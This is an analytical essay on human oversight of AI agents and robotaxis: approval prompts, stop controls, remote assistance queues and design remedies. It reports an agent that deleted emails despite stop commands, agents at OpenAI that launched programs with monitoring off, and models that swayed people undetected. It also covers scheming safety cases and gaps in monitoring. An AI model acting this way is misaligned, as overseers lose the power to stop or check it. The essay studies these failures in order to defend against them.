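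Outsiders have few ways to check such figures. Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, had to test it inside Claude Code and could score only the actions that the agent attempted. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) object more generally that commercial agents tend to offer a choice between constant permission requests and AI review that users cannot always control.

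A classifier that reads only the command has the same difficulty with the "clean" command as a person does. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changed and gives a summary to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper let harm through in 8% of 102 tasks where the harm lay in a project's files rather than the command, compared with 35% to 94% for six existing systems. It blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks. The researchers designed most of these tasks themselves. Their version of auto mode used a different AI model as its classifier, so the comparison does not measure Anthropic's product. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, such as a sent email, so it keeps the network disconnected.

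### What remains for the user

Auto mode is now the default mode for Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users who keep that setting no longer see most approval prompts.

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only the user knows what they meant. Even a very capable classifier can't recover information missing from the request. The stress test supports that premise, since the classifier failed where the requests were ambiguous. But the user's knowledge helps only if the user applies it to the action on the screen, and most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were dangerous however the task was interpreted.

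Auto mode still asks users to approve some actions. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks for permission. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If users then approved as readily as the testers did, they would let through 85% of what the classifier had stopped. They would probably approve less than that, because prompts that follow a block are rarer and give users a reason to be suspicious. Anthropic does not rely on these prompts to prevent code or secrets from being sent outside the organisation. The classifier is designed never to approve such actions, and a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

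Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice can be sound despite the testers' poor results, because an engineer who examines three changes a week to a database they know well has a much easier task than someone answering their fiftieth approval prompt of the afternoon.

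## People stopping AI systems or taking over from them

A stop control acts on a system that is already running, whereas an approval prompt comes before an action. If nobody uses the stop control, the system carries on, and stopping it late cannot undo what it has already done. Taking over is harder than stopping because the person must also do the system's job.

### What a working stop needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people need the right information and must notice and understand it. To intervene, they need permission, skill and an action that is available and would reduce the risk. For a stop control, this comes down to five conditions:

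- someone is watching, or an alarm reaches someone, while there is still time;
- the control is within reach;
- that person has the authority to use it;
- the command takes effect even when the system is misbehaving;
- the system has a safe state to stop in.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

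### A stop command that an agent ignored

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to accounts such as email. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway.

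Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces her post of 23 February and quotes a screenshot in which she told the agent it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

Yue was watching, had full authority over her own inbox, and stopping the agent would have been safe at any point. From where she was, she could send the agent messages, but these did not stop it. An agent processes a message as more text, so it may not read the message until it finishes what it is doing, or may read it and carry on. The reports do not establish which happened here. Ending the program from the operating system worked because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation, but Yue could not do that from where she was.

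Yue had earlier tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved well. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, includes her explanation that the larger inbox triggered compaction. In compaction, an agent condenses its earlier conversation to make room for new material. The condensed version apparently left out the instruction to wait. If so, a test on an inbox too small to trigger compaction could not have revealed the fault.

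The amount of damage is uncertain. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete them. These accounts all rest on Yue's posts and screenshots, which are good first-hand evidence that the agent did not stop. Nobody has published a technical investigation of why it didn't.

### The San Francisco blackout

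Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs remote assistance agents who respond to requests from its cars. The agents give the software guidance but do not normally steer. A request for confirmation works like an approval prompt because the car waits for an answer, but a car waiting in a traffic lane can cause harm.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

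Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but its cars had little trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual level. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which adds up to at least 53 hours. Some of those stops were due to ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

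The figure of 1,500 counts robotaxi stops rather than cars, though news reports often describe it as 1,500 stalled robotaxis, as does SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

During the blackout, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for moving cars 31 times, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline was separate from remote assistance, but the blackout overloaded both. Only Waymo could stop the fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads. The company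 complied.

### Why staffing for average demand fails

Seven companies declined to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars need remote help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The following example therefore uses assumed numbers.

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each sends a request every 100 minutes on average, or 8 a minute across the fleet. Twenty agents who each take half a minute to answer a request can handle 40 a minute, five times the average demand. If the cars get into difficulty independently, the number of requests per minute has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8. A minute with more than 40 requests would be over 11 standard deviations above the average, so cars would practically never have to wait.

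Now suppose a blackout makes every car send a request after each 10 minutes of driving. Demand rises to 80 requests a minute, twice what the agents can handle. Because a waiting car sends no new requests, the queue levels off when 400 cars are moving and 400 are standing still. The moving cars then send 40 requests a minute, which the agents can handle, and each stopped car waits 400/40 = 10 minutes for an answer. About 250 cars would be standing still ten minutes after the blackout began, and 380 after half an hour.

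This weakness is easy to overlook as a fleet grows, because random peaks even out and the fleet seems to need fewer agents per car. To cover the average plus three standard deviations, a fleet of 80 cars needs capacity for about 3.5 requests a minute and a fleet of 800 needs about 16.5, so ten times as many cars need less than five times the staff. But when one event affects every car, the number of requests rises in proportion to the size of the fleet.

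The table compares three remedies in the same example.

| Change | Cars standing in traffic | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | About 45 | Under 1 minute |
| Half the cars parked off the road | About 25 | Under 1 minute |
| Cars send requests a quarter as often | 10 | Half a minute |

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a company director telling the city's supervisors that Waymo can now inform its whole fleet of an outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact anyone. The company has also added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This could shorten the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension of service. In the example, the queue reaches nearly its full size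 in that time.

The robotics researcher Missy Cummings wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for large failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would help in more kinds of emergency than Waymo's change, which helps only when signals fail, but they would have little to do on most days. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 70 had attended only to the 829 cars in the blackout, each would still have had about 12 cars.

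Some failures, such as a car running out of power, cannot be fixed by adding remote staff. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck again in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, this time in traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power.

### When standing still is dangerous

An emergency stop works on a factory machine because the machine is usually safer when it is still, but stopping a car in moving traffic does not usually make it safer. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police attributed this to a "system failure", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic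 passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries.

Several American companies told Markey's office that their cars often respond to a lost connection by pulling over. Pulling over is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car must still be able to find and reach the roadside without help, and a car at the front of a line of traffic at a junction may have nowhere to pull over. The cars in San Francisco had a different problem, since many were still connected and waiting in a queue for help.

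### When the remote agent is wrong

A person's quick answer can also be worse than no answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote agent a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

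The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In Austin, the car stopped correctly but then followed dangerous advice from an agent. Investigators have not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

Markey's report criticises Waymo for employing half of its remote agents overseas, partly because signals take longer to reach them. But the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan. The average one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American agents and 250 for those overseas, and the extra tenth of a second matters little when a stationary car may wait minutes for an answer. Delay matters more when people drive remotely, as Tesla's operators may do at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, with a delay of 300 milliseconds, the car moves about 1.3 metres before the operator sees where it was.

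Remote agents can also do things the software cannot. After a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, an agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

### Safety drivers

A safety driver sits in an automated car during testing and takes over if it makes a mistake. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigators reconstructed the last seconds:

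| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, but the software does not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay, meant to prevent braking for false alarms |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel |

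The driver braked only after the impact. If a person needs about 1.5 seconds to react to an alarm and brake, the alarm came 1.3 seconds too late for the driver to brake before the impact. The NTSB concluded that a driver who was watching the road would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a mobile phone.

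The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and too little protection against complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. It recorded its drivers on video but rarely looked at the recordings.

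These findings fit the research on long watches, but a single crash cannot show how often safety drivers miss a danger. There is also little recent public evidence. California has long collected counts of takeovers during testing, but these counts omit times when a driver should have taken over and did not, so they do not give a miss rate.

Companies still rely on safety drivers. Tesla admitted to a Californian regulator that its robotaxi service used both human drivers in the cars and remote operators, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after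 construction zone incidents*. A person in the car doesn't have to wait for remote help, but must stay attentive through long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

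- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the two articles address all five conditions for a working stop. But they set no maximum response time or miss rate, so a stop button could still work too slowly. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact.

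For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Confirming separately makes the two checks less dependent on each other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each overseer would leave the responsibility to the other.

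These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, which have separate EU approval rules, and a personal email assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

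### Keeping AI safeguards up to date

An AI safeguard can stop working when the system around it changes, even if no part of the safeguard breaks. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars. The company says they worked in smaller outages, but after the San Francisco blackout it was still adjusting them to the size of its fleet.

Alert settings can go out of date in the same way. In the queue example, a fleet of 80 cars sends 0.8 requests a minute on average, so an alert set at 5 a minute would be a good sign of trouble. Once the fleet grows to 800 cars and sends 8 a minute, the alert would sound almost constantly. If someone then raised the limit to 100, the alert would not sound during the blackout, when demand peaks at 80 a minute.

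Contact arrangements also need upkeep, because a correct phone number is useless if nobody answers. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The 53-minute wait was 106 times that limit. City agencies also wanted Waymo's software to receive their notices of areas to avoid, but the company's representative would not commit to this at a hearing in March. A direct feed would spare firefighters the phone call, though somebody would have to check that it still worked after each software update.

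A correction can also fail to last or to cover new cases. California's regulator noted that Waymo's freeway incidents in November 2026 came after the company had taken corrective action in response to similar ones in May.

Little public evidence shows how often poor upkeep disables AI safeguards. The blackout is the best-documented case of an outdated setting, and the evidence for it comes largely from Waymo's own account. Uber's unwatched recordings are an example of neglected monitoring. Out-of-date contact lists could plausibly cause harm, but no well-documented AI accident has been traced to one. Companies seldom publish the results of routine checks, so outsiders cannot tell how often stop controls have hidden failures.

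## Which design lessons carry over to AI safeguards

AI safeguards are too new to have long accident records, so designers often borrow remedies from industries that do. The case for borrowing is an argument by analogy:

1. Human-operated safeguards fail more often when danger is rare, requests are frequent, time is short, activation is costly or the operator has had no practice.
2. Some AI safeguards work under the same conditions.
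3. Certain remedies have reduced such failures elsewhere.
4. The same remedies should therefore help with AI safeguards.

### How strong the premises are

The first premise is well supported, though the evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others. Experiments show that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and that they lose skills within months if they don't practise them. The evidence that people hesitate to use safeguards that are costly to activate comes mostly from accident records, such as those of Cirrus pilots, where other causes are harder to rule out.

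The second premise is true of only some safeguards. A developer answering approval prompts gets many requests, few of them dangerous, and loses time by refusing. A safety driver has seconds to react and seldom practises taking over. But an engineer who reviews only a few important changes a week faces almost none of these conditions, so a remedy for fatigue would help little.

The third premise is the weakest, because several remedies had modest effects even in the industries that invented them. Refresher courses in which miners only watched a demonstration made no measurable difference. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and six failed. A remedy may also have worked because of something that AI lacks. For example, practice with a Cirrus parachute stays useful because the parachute behaves the same way every year.

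### How AI systems differ from older hazards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The argument relied partly on human oversight, assuming that employees under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm unless they are extremely good at concealment. A model under similar supervision would then need the same skill, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have it.

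In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) rejected as unproven the assumption that ordinary supervision is enough when an AI system isn't hiding anything. Ordinary supervision has failed even when nobody was hiding anything. In 2012, for example, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The reviewers also listed ways in which AI systems are harder to supervise than employees.

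One difficulty in overseeing AI agents is the speed and volume of their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week and that people review about 50, or one in 2,000. Better training could not enable those reviewers to read the rest of the flagged records.

Copies of a model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain error on any day. If the errors are independent, a reviewer sees about one a day. If a shared flaw causes them, the reviewer may see none for years and then 1,000 in one day. Waymo's cars produced a similar surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout.

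AI reviewers also share weaknesses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, so using different systems helps. But the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which combining systems would increase.

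The hazard changes with each model version, so a test of one version does not guarantee the safety of the next. Reviewers' experience may also go out of date. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems can make mistakes unlike human ones, and that training them on human approval tends to leave the errors that people overlook.

Unlike a physical hazard such as a leaking tank, an AI agent can also influence the person overseeing it through its output. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, although time pressure and weak oversight may have contributed. Designers can reduce this influence by withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Anthropic does with its classifier.

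Finally, there may be no safe state to stop in. An agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases could leave both incomplete.

These objections show that Google DeepMind had not justified its reliance on oversight, but they do not show that oversight fails. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. Much of their evidence about problems with human reviewers, such as automation bias and alert fatigue, comes from older industries, so their criticism also relies partly on analogy.

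### The case for designing better oversight

Gaube and colleagues acknowledge many of the same weaknesses but treat them as problems for designers to solve. In their framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and give no credit for simply having an overseer.

The framework separates three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. The systemic layer partly addresses the objection about speed, because someone studying last month's errors does not have to keep pace with the agent. However, this layer cannot help if the first error is irreversible.

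Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who oversees a system, what information they receive and when they may intervene. Barrett and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind's paper for leaving out such details, including reviewers' roles, response times and shutdown arrangements. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors.

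*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that design matters. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that only earlier steps revealed. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data that the user had said not to share.

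| What the volunteer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The volunteers became more cautious, but they also got better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones. In the signal detection model, their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the last display. Most of the improvement came from having more information, and the gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. Forbidden requests were far more common in the study than in real work, so people would probably miss a larger share of them in practice.

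### Inserting tests to measure misses

To tell whether a remedy works, designers need to know how many dangerous actions get through, and real incidents are too rare to show this. Suppose a developer answers 100 approval prompts a day for 250 days a year, and one in 5,000 is for a dangerous action. The developer would then see 25,000 prompts a year, 5 of them for dangerous actions. If the developer missed 86% of these, as Anthropic's testers did, about 4 of the 5 would get through.

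Five demands provide very little evidence of how reliable a reviewer is. If the developer misses 4 of them, the estimated miss rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to over 99%. Collecting 100 demands would take 20 years. The developer might not learn of the misses, because a wrongly approved command looks like any other until someone discovers the damage.

A company can instead insert fictitious dangerous commands, as airports do with pictures of weapons. The number it needs depends on the question:

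| Question | Inserted tests needed |
|---|---|
| What is the miss rate, to within 10 percentage points, if it is near 86%? | About 50 |
| What is it to within 5 points? | About 190 |
| Did a new design lower it from 86% to 70%? (80% chance of detecting the change) | About 100 before and 100 after |
| Is it below 10%? | 29, if the reviewer misses none |

If one in every 250 prompts were a test, there would be 100 tests a year, or about two a week. Each person on a team of 20 would get five a year, enough to measure the team's average but not to identify who needs help. The company should also track how often people refuse harmless actions.

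Researchers have also planted errors in AI output to test the people who check it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors overall, 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. The experts seldom changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI system, so noticing an error did not always lead to a correction.

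Reviewers' own assessments are a poor measure of how well they are doing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects, because their generic checks could not reveal them.

Inserted tests can therefore also measure how often reviewers of AI miss problems. Their effect on these reviewers' alertness is untested, although extra searches with feedback did make people more alert in the laboratory. Pistillo and colleagues write that no AI company has published such a test of the staff who review flagged records, and warn that the results would probably be too favourable because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A company would also have to update its test commands for each new model, or it would be measuring how well reviewers catch the errors of older models.

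### Reserving people for important decisions

Giving people fewer decisions could leave them more time for each one and make dangerous prompts a larger share of those they review. Suppose a filter sends the developer in the example only 5 of the 100 daily prompts, but includes 89% of the dangerous ones. The share of prompts that are dangerous then rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 280. People took 33 seconds per decision with Hossain and colleagues' most effective display. At that pace, 100 decisions would take 55 minutes a day, while five would take less than three minutes.

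People also dislike checking everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or areas where they knew the system was weak. The researchers studied how the work felt and did not compare how many errors each approach caught.

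Experiments that did measure errors give less reason for optimism. In Yan's study, letting users set standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied different rules to recorded runs of AI agents. Asking only about high-severity actions, instead of every action that changes data, reduced prompts in harmless runs from 1,895 to 1,087, but would have asked about only 9 of 29 attacks instead of 18.

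People can notice problems that no filter was designed to find. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes 22 incidents in one working AI system. People discovered about 70% of them by looking at the output as a user would see it. Automated tests caught almost none of the incidents in which the output looked plausible but was wrong. One system is weak evidence, but it is a reason to have people also check a random sample of the work that the filter marks as safe.

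This lesson therefore carries over only partly. Fewer prompts help if the filter selects the right ones and reviewers get better information about them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies also publish a list of decisions that only people may make, such as approving large training runs, and test those people with flawed proposals to check that they don't simply accept them. Nobody has yet reported the results of such a test.

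### Refusing when nobody answers

Most approval prompts already block the action by default, because the agent waits until someone responds. This protects against a reviewer who is absent, but not one who approves actions without checking them carefully. If a reviewer leaves 10% of prompts unanswered and misses 86% of the dangerous actions in the rest, about 77% of dangerous actions still go ahead.

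Refusal helps more when it also covers cases with incomplete evidence. Hossain and colleagues built an automatic gate that blocked an action if it broke the user's instructions or if the records didn't show whether it did. With one agent, the gate cut the share of attacks that caused forbidden effects from 43% to 5%, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. This supports refusing in doubtful cases, although the gate decided without waiting for a person.

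Approval prompts delay work, which gives people a strong reason to switch them off. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for people. A developer may return from lunch, for example, to find that an agent stopped after two minutes.

Waiting by default doesn't carry over to situations where waiting is dangerous, as it was for the robotaxis that stopped in traffic. Designers therefore have to choose a safe default for each action, such as having an agent leave a file undeleted overnight or having a car pull off the road.

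### Buying time with delays and reversible actions

A delay gives people more time to respond, but it has to cover their whole response. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Holding the agent's outgoing messages for 20 minutes would have given people time to notice the problem but not to stop it. A three-hour hold would have been long enough, but too slow for many kinds of work.

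If people can reverse an action, they can respond after it has happened. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, and labelled 115 (57%) of the 203 that change something as irreversible. Anthropic's estimate is much lower, at 0.8%, but it is a share of the actions agents take rather than of the tools available to them. Waghmare and Sufi's labels are also drafts. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and most of the others were changed to harder to undo.

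Restoring an earlier copy can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file undid the agent's edit but also erased changes someone had made afterwards. Merging the versions instead kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

Reversibility has worked in some tests with AI, mainly for files and databases under the user's control. It does not work for messages that people have read or secrets that have leaked. Isolating an agent from the rest of the computer works only if someone has configured the isolation correctly, as Wang and colleagues point out. Anthropic calls its own version safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

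### Rehearsing stopping and restoring

The evidence that rehearsal helps comes from mines and cockpits, so we can apply it to AI only by analogy. The analogy is close because people seldom need to stop an AI system in an emergency and can easily forget how. Drills could also reveal problems like the one Summer Yue had when she tried and failed to stop OpenClaw from her phone. A useful drill would have someone stop the full-sized system from wherever they are likely to be in an emergency, and would record how long the agent keeps acting.

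People need to practise restoring an AI agent because it involves more than reloading an old version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested procedure that covers the agent's settings, memory and connected tools. In a small experiment, *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that reloading a saved copy of an agent's instructions restored its earlier behaviour, but asking an AI system to write replacement instructions did not fully restore it. Neither method could take back answers that users had already received.

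Many AI agent designs include no way to undo an agent's changes, so people have no recovery procedure to rehearse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memories between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to reverse earlier changes. As in chemical plants, drills would barely test the decision to stop the system. A company would also need to repeat the drills after major updates, because a new model or tool can change what the stop command does.

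### Logging bypasses

Software can record bypasses automatically, so they are easier to track in AI systems than on factory machines. Anthropic's counts of sessions without permission checks show that a company can collect the data. Connecting bypasses to harm is harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, or 28%, users had let the agent act without approval. That does not show how much bypassing raises the risk, because nobody knows what share of all comparable sessions ran without approval. A company that logged both bypasses and damage could calculate the added risk.

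Logging a bypass helps only if someone acts on the log, as the inhibited alarm on the Deepwater Horizon showed. Ending bypasses automatically may work better. According to Anthropic, when a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any standing permission broad enough to let arbitrary code run, and restores it when the user leaves that mode. No published comparison shows how much harm this prevents.

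Unlike a guarded machine, an AI system may disable its own safeguard. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have launched programs with monitoring turned off. The log must therefore be stored where the agent cannot change it, and it must cover the agent's actions as well as the user's.

### Naming who may stop the system

Giving a named person the authority to stop a system takes little effort and makes it harder for overseers to leave the responsibility to each other. No experiment has measured how much faster people stop an AI system when one of them clearly has the authority, so this lesson also rests on analogy.

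The authority to pause agents has to cover many agents at once. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, staff would need almost two years. They could review faster in an emergency, but someone with the authority to pause every affected agent could do so before the reviews are finished. Agents that share a model may share the fault, so stopping them all is more useful than it would be for unrelated machines.

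A named person can also become a scapegoat. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes blame overseers for failures that designers or managers caused. An overseer who expects a reprimand for every needless stop will hesitate, as a plant operator would. The company therefore has to decide in advance which signs justify a stop, provide a deputy for nights and holidays, and accept that some stops will prove unnecessary.
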